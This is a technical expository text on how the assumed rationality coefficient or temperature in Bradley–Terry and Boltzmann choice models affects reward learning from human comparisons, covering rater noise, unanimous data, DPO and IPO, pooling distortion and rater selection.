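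If the prior odds are even, β̂ changes how confident the learner is in one of these two rewards, but not which one it favours. With other candidates, β̂ can also change which reward the learner favours. Suppose a rater answers ten questions with true gaps of 1 and gets nine right. A rival reward of the same overall size puts most of its weight on something that barely varies in these clips, so it gives each pair a gap of only 0.2, but it agrees with all ten answers. At a β̂ of 1, the answers are 6.4 times as probable under the true reward as under the rival. At 2.2, the value that matches nine correct answers in ten, they are 5.6 times as probable under the true reward. At 10, they are about 6,200 times as probable under the rival, because the learner considers a mistake across a gap of 1 almost impossible.

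The learner goes wrong because every candidate reward has the same size. If it could scale rewards down, the true reward divided by 4.5 would fit the answers at a β̂ of 10 as well as the true reward does at 2.2.

### Experiments with a default, a fitted and a true β

Ghosal and colleagues studied this situation in simulated 10-by-10 grids of tiles in four colours. A reward function gives each colour a weight, and the squares of the weights sum to 1, which fixes the function's size. The learner started with 1,000 candidate functions, received five pieces of feedback and averaged the candidates, weighting each by its probability given the feedback. An agent then optimized this average reward. The researchers measured the agent's regret, defined here as the share of the possible improvement over a random policy that the agent missed.

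They compared a learner that used a default β̂ of 1, one that fitted β̂ in a calibration phase, and one that knew the true β. The feedback consisted of comparisons, demonstrations or emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt the robot. When the simulated person was much noisier than a β̂ of 1 implies, the fitted learner had far lower regret than the default one and nearly matched the learner that knew β. When the person was more consistent than that, all three had similar regret.

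In the second case, a low β̂ did leave the learned colour weights further from the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a reward function can change the weights without changing behaviour. Averaging may also contribute, because the average of many weight vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them, and it gets shorter as the learner becomes less certain. A low β̂ would then shrink the learned reward, whereas it inflates a reward whose size is free. This shrinkage does not affect regret, because the agent behaves the same if all rewards shrink together.

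Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β is worse. Proposition 3 generalizes the mirror-image example: after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ), where Δ is the true gap between the best option and the chosen one. Proposition 2 is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. When β̂ is zero, feedback doesn't change the learner's beliefs, and as β̂ approaches infinity, a single choice rules out every reward inconsistent with it. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them.

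The paper's Proposition 1 states that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest possible likelihood at every β̂. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is false in general. Suppose a perfect rater compares A, B and C from the first example, and the learner knows that A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. At every finite positive β̂, the likelihood is highest with B at 0.5, although its true return is 0.9. The ranking is still correct, so the mistake does not undermine the experimental finding about regret. But a low β̂ can still distort the spacing between rewards, even when every answer is correct.

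#### Systematic biases

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Some cared too little about later rewards, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. They all made Boltzmann choices with a β of 1, but based on their biased values, so no single β correctly described their choices in terms of the true rewards.

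Fitting β helped with the first two biases when the feedback consisted of demonstrations. For people who had both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner, and 0.05 for a learner with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting did not help with optimism. In some of the extreme cases, all candidate rewards explained the biased behaviour about equally well or equally badly, so no choice of β̂ could distinguish the true one. Fitting β also improved learning from shortsighted people's comparisons, but it improved learning from emergency stops only slightly.

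In another test with shortsighted demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to the fitted learner's, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

#### Choosing which questions to ask

When the learner chooses its own questions, an error in β̂ can also affect which kind of feedback it requests, because it uses β̂ to predict how much it will learn from each kind. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly consistent, but less informative when people were noisy. A noisy demonstrator can choose from a large number of actions, many of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can restrict the choice to two informative options.

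In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A learner that assumed β̂ = 1 for all three overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons, and correcting the β̂ it used to choose questions made a large difference. In another simulation, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable source, but trusted them too much. Here the β̂ it used to interpret the feedback mattered more than the β̂ it used to choose questions.

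#### The study with seven people

Seven people then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The learner fitted β on four reward functions and inferred the fifth.

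Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, most clearly, when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people made few mistakes. The 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not fully independent and the p-values may be too small. The study is good evidence that a shared default can be wrong for difficult feedback, but it does not show that fitting β improves learning from easy comparisons.

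### Is it safer to assume a low β?

Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone without a good estimate of β to choose a low value. That advice fails in the example with A, B and C, where assuming a β of 1 instead of 4 erases a real preference, while assuming 8 leaves the shape intact.

The main reason for the difference is the amount of data. After five answers, the greater danger is chance mistakes, and a low β̂ makes the learner give them less weight. With unlimited answers, the frequencies are exact, and the main risk is that the learner cannot reproduce them. The kind of restriction matters less. If A must be worth exactly 1 and C exactly 0, as when all candidate rewards have the same size, even an overestimate distorts the shape of the reward. At a β̂ of 10, the learner puts B at 0.95, which halves its gap to A, but it still prefers A. An underestimate by the same factor, to 1.6, makes A and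 B equal.

Another exception to the advice to set β̂ low arises when the learner chooses its own questions, because a learner that underestimates how informative comparisons are may not ask for them. A low β̂ is therefore a sensible precaution when the learner has only a few answers and doesn't choose the questions. With a large data set and bounded rewards, it is better to widen the bound or fit β along with the rewards.

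Two later papers tested the sensitivity to β in other settings. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a designer writes a reward function by hand and the learner adds a correction based on comparisons. The hand-written reward keeps its size, and penalties discourage corrections to pairs of trajectories that it already ranks correctly. If the hand-written reward correctly gives a pair a reward gap of 2, but the labels are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the gap that best fits the labels is 1. The learner would have to cancel half of the correct gap to fit them.

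The test used a small simulated garden where an agent waters tomatoes. The learner assumed a temperature of 1. Labels generated at a temperature of 1.1 did not affect performance, but labels generated at a temperature of 2 lowered it. Part of this drop probably came from the noise itself, which would also slow down a learner that knew the temperature. The test included no such learner for comparison, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the wrong assumption.

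The paper's theoretical guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the reward weights. Because the temperature T is 1, this limit is relative to the raters' noise. In a numerical check, the largest possible return was 6, and a constant that multiplies the guarantee's main term was about 405. If the raters were twice as consistent, the same return would be 12 in units of noise, and the constant would be about 163,000. The guarantee is weaker for more consistent raters because it must hold even when choices are nearly certain.

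Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from demonstrations and use a normal prior to restrict their size. For Atari games, they set the prior's standard deviation to 0.5 to match the approximate size of the rewards. To test the effect of a wrong β, they simulated four kinds of expert in gridworlds, from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each with all four values of β. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds.

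With little data, the learner did best when it was set to underestimate the expert's consistency. Across the tests, a slight underestimate also seemed better than an overestimate. This supports the advice of Ghosal and colleagues for small samples, but the experts gave demonstrations instead of comparisons. Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, which is weak evidence about the size or shape of its rewards.

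### Unanimous answers

A small sample may contain no mistakes. If raters prefer one clip to another in all ten comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap grows, and no finite gap fits best. This happens at every β̂, so calibrating the raters does not help.

All estimates are finite only if chains of wins lead from every item to every other. Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is also sufficient, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recounts. So even if one item beats another every time, the gap between them is finite if a chain of wins through other items leads from the loser to the winner. Suppose the on-time delivery always beats the spilled one, but the spilled one has beaten the late delivery once, and the late delivery has beaten the on-time one once. These last two wins form a chain from the spilled delivery to the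 on-time one, so all gaps are finite.

Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the other case, in which some fitted probabilities become exactly 0 or 1. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. Beforehand, a finite estimate is likely if there are many comparisons and the range of scores is small.

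Infinite estimates are more common when raters are consistent, because their frequency depends on the range of rewards relative to the noise. If the reward gap between two clips is 2T, ten answers all favour the better clip 28% of the time. With the same gap and half the T, they do so 83% of the time.

In the usual data for language models, nearly every pair is unanimous. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Fitting a separate reward to each response would make every gap infinite. Reward models avoid this because one network scores all responses and must give similar pairs similar gaps. If raters disagree about similar pairs, the fitted gaps are finite. *ResponseRank* concludes that standard reward learning gets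 the strength of preferences entirely from this generalization between comparisons.

#### When the penalty sets the scale

A common way to keep the gap finite is to subtract a penalty of (κ/2)g² from the log-likelihood, where g is the learned gap and κ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same effect as a normal prior for the gap with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√κ. For n wins in n comparisons, the best gap solves

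nβ̂/(1 + exp(β̂g)) = κg.

The left side is the pull of the answers towards a larger gap, and the right side is the pull of the penalty towards zero. Ten wins in ten give:

| Assumed β̂ | Gap at κ = 1 | Gap at κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

When β̂ is 1, the same ten answers produce a gap of 1.6 or 3.4 depending on κ, so the penalty sets the scale. With the penalty, the simple rule for a wrong β̂ also no longer holds. Doubling β̂ from 1 to 2 would halve the gap if its size were unrestricted, but at κ = 1 it lowers the gap by only a fifth.

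The estimated reward gap also grows with the number of times a comparison is repeated, even when the raters always agree. At κ = 1 and β̂ = 1, one win in one comparison gives a gap of 0.4, ten in ten give 1.6, and a hundred in a hundred give 3.4. If raters judge a scratched car ten times and a serious crash once, and are unanimous about both, the scratch gets the larger penalty, because the learned rewards partly reflect how often the researcher asked each question.

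Stopping the training early has a similar effect. Under plain gradient descent, the gap for a unanimous pair grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a β̂ of 1, training ten times as long eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap, even without new evidence about the reward.

### Unanimous answers without a reward model

An infinite gap also disables the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model. The best policy depends on the gap divided by the penalty weight λ, so the losing response gets probability zero however large λ is.

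Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify this as a weakness of direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. The data can look unanimous even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about half the time. With only one answer per pair, the data always look unanimous.

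Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model offers some protection because in practice it underfits such data. In the example above, with a penalty of κ = 1 on the reward model, the fitted reward gap after ten wins in ten is 1.6. For two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, the trained model then chooses the winner 84% of the time at λ = 1 and 58% of the time at λ = 5. The designer's choice of λ affects the result again, but so does κ, which few would think of as a setting for the language model's behaviour.

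Their experiment used three responses and one comparison for each pair. When the comparisons formed a ranking, direct preference optimization produced a policy that always gave the top response, at every penalty weight they tried. Such a data set breaks Ford's condition, because no lower-ranked response beats a higher one. The only other possible outcome is a cycle, in which each response wins once. A cycle satisfies the condition, and the Bradley–Terry model then gives all three responses the same reward.

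Azar and colleagues propose a method called identity preference optimization, which replaces the log-odds in the objective with the choice probability itself. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the incentive to move away from the reference model stays finite. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the data, the trained model's log-odds are (p − ½)/λ, where p is the probability that raters prefer the first. Direct preference optimization gives log(p/(1 − p))/λ instead. At λ = 0.5 and a true reward gap of 1, the two methods lead to these results:

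| Raters' β* | Raters prefer the better response | Direct preference optimization chooses it | Identity preference optimization chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 68% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 73% |

The raters' consistency still affects the outcome of identity preference optimization, but only within limits. The drawback is that the method loses most of the information about large reward gaps. Preferences of 99% and 99.99% imply gaps of 4.6T and 9.2T, yet they have almost the same effect on the trained model.

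*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that identity preference optimization minimizes a squared error that discourages large changes in the relative probabilities of two compared responses. This constraint does not necessarily protect the model's behaviour on other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that after training on a set of human preferences, both methods did significantly worse on unrelated common-sense and mathematics tests. A third method, which added an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model, kept its performance.

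## Temperatures that differ between raters or comparisons

Assuming the wrong temperature changes only the scale of freely adjustable rewards, provided the true temperature is the same for every pair. If it varies, the learned reward gaps for pairs that raters judge less consistently shrink relative to the others. No single assumed temperature can restore the correct ratios between gaps, because changing it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

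### Qualities that are hard to judge

Suppose raters compare a language model's answers, which differ in style and accuracy, and each unit of either quality adds 1 to an answer's true reward. Raters can judge style easily, so they do it at T = 1. Accuracy takes effort to check, and they judge it at T = 4. They prefer an answer with one more unit of style 73% of the time, but one with one more unit of accuracy only 56% of the time. A learner that assumes T = 1 for both qualities gives style a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.25.

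These weights can change the best policy. If the model can gain either half a unit of style or a full unit of accuracy, the gain in accuracy is worth twice as much. But the learned reward is 0.5 for the gain in style and 0.25 for the gain in accuracy, so training favours style.

More answers only help to establish which answer is more accurate; they do not correct the weights. Even establishing this takes more answers at a high temperature. By Xing's lower bound, telling a gap of +1 from one of −1 with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 4 answers at T = 1 and at least 53 at T = 4.

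Whether the additivity test would reveal the wrong weights depends on how raters judge pairs that differ in both qualities. When one answer has an extra unit of style and the other an extra unit of accuracy, raters who weigh the qualities correctly split evenly. The learner predicts that they choose the stylish answer 68% of the time, so the test detects the mismatch. But a rater who overlooks a factual error still sees the style. If the log-odds are the style gap plus a quarter of the accuracy gap, a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 1 and 0.25 fits the choices perfectly, and the test doesn't reveal that the weights are wrong. Xing names fluency, length, format and confidence as features that raters can check easily, and learned rewards could overweight any of them in this way.

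### Raters who share a reward but differ in consistency

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that several influential language model projects treated all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Pooling answers this way distorts the learned rewards even if everyone wants the same thing.

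Let half the raters have a rationality coefficient β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 4. For a reward gap of 1, they prefer the better trajectory 62% and 98% of the time, which averages to 80%. The log-odds of the pooled answers are 1.40. For a gap of 3, the two groups reach 82% and almost 100%, and the pooled log-odds are 2.30:

| True gap | Pooled frequency | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per unit of gap |
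|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 0.22 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 5.70 | 0.57 |

For tiny reward gaps, the pool behaves like a single rater with the average β of 2.25. Once the consistent raters are unanimous, only the noisy raters' choices change as the gap grows, and each additional unit adds about 0.5 to the pooled log-odds. A gap three times as large therefore looks only 1.6 times as large.

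This error changes which gambles an agent takes. If a win is worth 1 more than a safe outcome and a loss is worth 3 less, gambling between the win and the loss is worthwhile only when the chance of winning exceeds 75%. If the raters compare the safe outcome with the win and with the loss, the learned gaps are 1.40 and 2.30, and the agent's threshold falls to 62%. At a 70% chance of winning, the agent therefore gambles and does 0.2 worse on average than if it had chosen the safe outcome.

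As long as the same mix of raters judges every pair, the pooled frequency of choosing the higher-reward clip still rises steadily with the reward gap. Assuming a single β then amounts to using the wrong link function, and a learner that fitted the link function along with the rewards could recover its shape from a rich enough set of comparisons. This fails if careful raters judge one kind of clip and careless raters another. If the data record who gave each answer and the raters' sets of pairs overlap, the learner can handle both cases by fitting a separate β for each person.

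### Raters who disagree

Now suppose the two halves have opposite preferences of equal strength. The consistent raters gain 1 more from trajectory A than from trajectory B, and the noisy raters gain 1 more from B than from A, so the average gap is zero. But 98% of the consistent raters' answers favour A, and so do 38% of the noisy raters' answers, because the noisy raters often choose against their own preference. Across both halves, 68% of answers favour A.

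The noisy half would have to care eight times as much as the other half for A's share of the comparisons to return to 50%. If they care only twice as much, A still wins 63% of the comparisons, although B has the higher average reward. Pooling gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether because they have more time, read the language better or find their own preference easier to recognize in a clip.

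### Long and short trajectories

The temperature can also depend on the length of the clips. If one clip earns d more reward than another at every step, their undiscounted returns differ by nd after n steps. With a fixed T, the log-odds of preferring the better clip are nd/T, so clips four times as long have log-odds four times as large.

This assumes that the rater's error is as large for a long clip as for a short one. If the rater instead misjudges each step independently, the errors partly cancel. Their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of n. Fourfold length then quadruples the gap but doubles the noise, and the gap only doubles relative to the noise. A rater who makes the same error at every step, for example by misreading the speed throughout, is no more accurate on long clips than on short ones:

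| Source of the error | Gap at fourfold length | Noise | Gap relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error per clip | × 4 | × 1 | × 4 |
| Independent error at each step | × 4 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Same error at every step | × 4 | × 4 | × 1 |

If raters make independent errors at each step, T might be 1 for clips of 25 steps and 2 for clips of 100. A gap of 4 between two long clips then gives log-odds of about 2, and a learner that fixes T at 1 infers a gap of about 2. If spills appear in short clips and detours only in long ones, the learner gives detours half the weight they should have. The link function also changes with clip length, because the sum of many independent errors is close to normal.

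Comparing clips of equal length avoids the problem, but leaves undetermined any constant added to the reward at every step. Alternatively, a researcher can measure how the noise grows with length by showing raters two short clips, and then two long clips in which each of the short ones repeats four times. Without discounting, returns add up over steps, so the difference in return between the long clips is exactly four times the difference between the short ones. The ratio of the log-odds then shows how T depends on length, even if T itself is unknown. If the log-odds only double, T has doubled.

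### What pooling can cost on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a model trained on pooled comparisons can serve its users on average. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The paper calls β the temperature, but β multiplies the utility gap, so it is the rationality coefficient. All users share the same β. Utilities are limited to between 0 and 1, which fixes their scale by assumption. Since no gap can exceed 1, the log-odds of a user's choice never exceed β. With a β of 5, users choose the option they prefer at most 99.3% of the time, however strong the preference. Users differ in what they want and how strongly they want it, and a difference in strength has the same effect on their choices as a difference in β.

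The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means that users' average utility may be only a fifth of what was possible.

#### A population that looks indifferent

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user answers only one question, even with unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small minority has a utility of 1 for one response, *a*, and 0 for all others. The majority has a utility of 0 for *a* and a tiny utility ε for every other response. At β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the minority chooses *a* over any other response almost every time, about 50 percentage points above an even split. The majority chooses *a* 47.5% of the time, 2.5 points below an even split. If the minority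 makes up 4.8% of the population, the two effects cancel and the population splits evenly on every pair of responses.

The average utility of a is 0.048, and that of every other response is 0.0095, so a is five times as good. But the answers are indistinguishable from coin flips, and they would look the same if any other response were the favourite. With many responses, no method can do much better than pick one at random. For very small ε, the ratio between the average utilities is

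D = (β/4) / (1/(1 + exp(−β)) − ½),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The numerator comes from the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which determines how visible a mild preference is, and the denominator from its height at the largest possible gap.

Greater consistency only makes this problem worse, although some consistency was useful when comparing a single rater's trajectories. At a low β, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of utility gaps, so the average choice frequency reflects the average gap and D is close to 1. At a high β, the curve flattens for large gaps, and an intense preference adds little more to the vote than a moderate one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for two responses, where two populations can give identical answer frequencies but have different average reward gaps unless the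 link is a straight line.

#### Bounds for standard training

Standard preference training fits one Bradley–Terry reward to all raters' answers and then maximizes it. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against opponents drawn as in the data. Halpern and colleagues prove this from the fact that, at the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each reward is zero, so each response's predicted share of wins equals its observed share. The predicted share rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

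If nothing holds the policy close to a reference model, training therefore chooses the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this choice is at most D², and that for large β it can reach about β, twice the unavoidable amount:

| β | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper bound for standard training, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
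| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

With a limit on how far the policy may depart from the reference model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, and at β = 10 the following utilities show the effect:

| Users | Share | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.97% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.03% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response c almost always beats a and b. Because a few users strongly prefer b, it beats c 0.035% of the time, while a beats c 0.027% of the time. If c appears in the data about 22,000 times as often as either a or b, these rare wins determine the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. Users prefer a to b in 73% of direct comparisons, but there are too few of these to change the ranking. Suppose the reference model gives a and b equal probability and almost never produces c. Under the limit, training can move probability between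 a and b, but not to c. It therefore shifts probability to b, although the average utility of a is 333 times as high.

The result depends on data that differ greatly from what the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the data match the model's output. If researchers draw the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion has no upper bound for any β. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as the two-stage method in this analysis.

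#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is how much more often users prefer its response to the other's. The method returns an equilibrium policy, which no other permitted policy beats on average.

Its distortion is never more than D, with or without a limit on departures from the reference model and however the researcher samples the pairs. The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that bounds it. For each user, the probability of preferring x to y exceeds one half by at most

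(β/4) · u(x) − (1/(1 + exp(−β)) − ½) · u(y).

Averaging over users turns each u into an average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, so the averaged expression is at least zero when x comes from the equilibrium policy and y from the best permitted policy. Rearranging it shows that the best permitted policy's average utility is at most D times the equilibrium policy's. In the example with three responses, the game only involves responses that a permitted policy can produce in significant numbers, so the users' 73% preference for a over b determines the outcome.

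These worst cases do not show how much utility ordinary populations lose. The guarantee also assumes that all users have the same β. Nash learning uses the same pooled frequencies as standard training, so if some users are more consistent, it would also favor the consistent half's choice in the 68% to 32% vote.

Asking each user more than one question could reveal more. In the population that looks indifferent, someone who chooses *a* over one response will probably choose it over the next, and this correlation distinguishes *a* from the other responses. Standard training and Nash learning cannot use the correlation because they ignore who gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues describe results for models with linear rewards where, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how the types of people are distributed.

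### Estimating consistency from the rater's circumstances

When raters share a reward function, a learner can estimate their consistency along with the rewards. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, a rater with characteristics x has the rationality coefficient

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x).

The researcher chooses the functions ψ₀ and ψ in advance, and the learner estimates the weights γ and the reward function from the answers. The coefficient may be negative, which describes a rater who tends to prefer the worse response.

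The paper requires that the known part of β, ψ₀, is not zero everywhere, because otherwise one could double γ, halve all rewards and predict the same answers. For example, let x be 0 for lay raters and 1 for experts, and let β(x) = 1 + γx. If lay raters prefer a response 73% of the time and experts prefer it 95% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the reward gap is about 1 and γ is about 2. With a reward shared by both groups, the data determine that experts are about three times as consistent, but the scale comes from fixing lay raters' β at 1. This fixes the scale only if the adjustable part cannot reproduce the fixed part. With β(x) = 1 + γ₀ + γ₁x, the learner could double β for every rater by changing γ₀ and γ₁, then halve all rewards and predict the same answers, so the scale would again be undetermined.

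Fitting the rewards and γ together is harder than fitting the rewards alone, because the training loss need not be convex in both at once. It is convex in either one when the other is fixed, so the researchers update the two in turn by gradient descent. They guarantee convergence only if the starting point is close to the true values and both the raters and the compared responses are varied enough.

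Consistency can also vary with the topic. Liu and colleagues observe that the same annotator may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. A β that depends on the topic is harder to identify than one that depends on the rater, because experts and lay raters can judge the same pair, with the same reward gap, while medical and cooking questions involve different pairs, whose reward gaps may differ. If raters choose the better medical answer 62% of the time and the better cooking answer 82% of the time, the reward gap may be three times as large in cooking, or T may be three times as high in medicine.

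Temperatures can be compared between topics by assuming that some feature has the same value in each. If a unit of style is worth the same in medicine and cooking, but its effect on the log-odds is a third as large in medicine, then T is three times as high in medicine. This result is wrong if people care less about style when their health is at stake.

### Lower β for answers that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each answer its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as the belief that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The rationality coefficient for that answer is

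β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

Three of four answers to a question may favour the biased response, and one the correct response. With β = 1 for all four, the best fit gives the biased response a reward that is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.02 for the three flagged answers and 0.98 for the trusted one, the correct response's reward is higher by about 3.6. The flagged answers still favour the biased response, but they have so little weight that the single trusted answer outweighs them. If all four answers were flagged, a low β would slow the learning of the bias but not reverse it.

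The researchers tested the method on a data set covering 29 kinds of bias, in which they had marked the biased response as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The language model trained with variable β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With a fixed β, it was correct about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. That fits the earlier result that using the same β for all comparisons mainly changes the scale of the rewards. Assigning β at random did not help either.

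The judge provides the information that the choices don't contain. For each kind of bias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to correct a judge that was systematically wrong. They chose k and θ using validation data with known correct answers. For the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points relative to the fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

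The experiment shows that a good judge can protect a learner from biased answers when some correct answers remain. It does not test whether the assigned β matches the consistency of real raters, because the researchers generated the labels. The paper also acknowledges a risk of paternalism, because a language model decides which of people's stated preferences to discount.

### Choosing which rater to ask

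If each rater's β is known, a learner can use the differences between raters to choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each new pair, it calculates how much an answer from each rater would improve the accuracy of this distribution on average, and asks the rater with the largest expected improvement.

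A rater who makes some mistakes is often a better choice than the most consistent one, because once it is clear which option is better, only mistakes can show how large the gap is. The most informative β is then about 2.4 for a gap of 1 and about 0.8 for a gap of 3.

Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with three features and 21 raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, their method learned the rewards more accurately than always asking the most consistent rater, choosing raters at random or always asking a rater with a β of 1. As its beliefs became more precise, the method chose raters with lower β. Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true reward for raters with any positive, finite β. The proof uses the known β to convert choice frequencies into reward gaps, so an error in β would carry over to the rewards.

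Freedman and colleagues add costs and planning, so an agent must decide at each step whether to ask someone or act on what it knows. In their example, a system recommends conferences to a student who finds applied papers worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The best conference depends on the size of the gaps between these values, and would be different if applied papers were worth 6. The system can consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50.

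The paper notes that the professor with a β of 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with a β of 50, who almost never makes a mistake. With these values, however, the advantage is tiny. Even 1,000 answers from the noisy professor would give a standard error of about 6 on the gap of 3 between applied and benchmark papers. The agent did well in experiments of 1,000 steps, but it could not have learned much about the size of the gaps from that professor's mistakes. A professor with a β of about 0.8 would have been far more useful.

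Freedman and colleagues also propose estimating β from preference data instead of assuming it. Their model fixes the scale by giving all raters one utility function with known lower and upper limits. If the best and worst items lie at these limits, the gap between them is known, and each rater's log-odds for that pair determine that rater's β. If the items lie inside the limits, the estimate of β is too low.

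### A free temperature for every pair

All these methods restrict how β may vary. Without such restrictions, as Ana's answers about the coffee robot showed, comparisons reveal no more than a ranking. Xing proves this with a short construction. Let ℓ be the log-odds that raters prefer item i to item j, and take any rewards v that rank each compared pair as the majority does. Then give the pair the coefficient

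β(i, j) = ℓ / (v(i) − v(j)).

This number is positive because ℓ and the reward gap have the same sign, and multiplying it by the gap gives exactly ℓ. Unlimited data would not help, because the construction already uses the exact frequencies.

If each pair may also have its own bias, the choices no longer determine even the ranking of the rewards, because the bias can account for any difference between the observed log-odds and those that the rewards predict. Such biases occur in the tilted-bar data, where each extra second that people spent looking at one bar instead of the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of difference in the true angle. Part of this increase may occur because people look longer at the option they are about to choose.

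A learner that assumes one temperature does not escape the problem. It produces a definite answer, and that answer can have the wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing constructs an example with three items whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. One version of it has these frequencies:

| Pair | True gap | True T | Better item preferred | Frequency in the Bradley–Terry fit |
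|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 5 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 75% |

When the three pairs are equally common, the fit assigns 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. It ranks B first because B's advantage over C is easy to see. An agent trained on these rewards would choose B, although A is better and raters chose it over B 60% of the time. The log-odds of A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but those of A over C are only 0.4, so the additivity test would detect a problem. It would not show which temperatures to correct.

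Xing points out that a prior or a larger reward model cannot determine from the same answers which explanation is correct, because the likelihood is equally high for all of them. The remedies rule out most of these explanations. Tying β to the rater keeps it the same across that person's comparisons, and a bias judge or a calibration task provides values from outside the choices. A more flexible model of β rules out fewer explanations. If a network could assign any positive β to each pair of responses, every correctly ordered reward function would fit equally well, and the learned shape would depend on the network's starting values and any penalties the designer added to the training.
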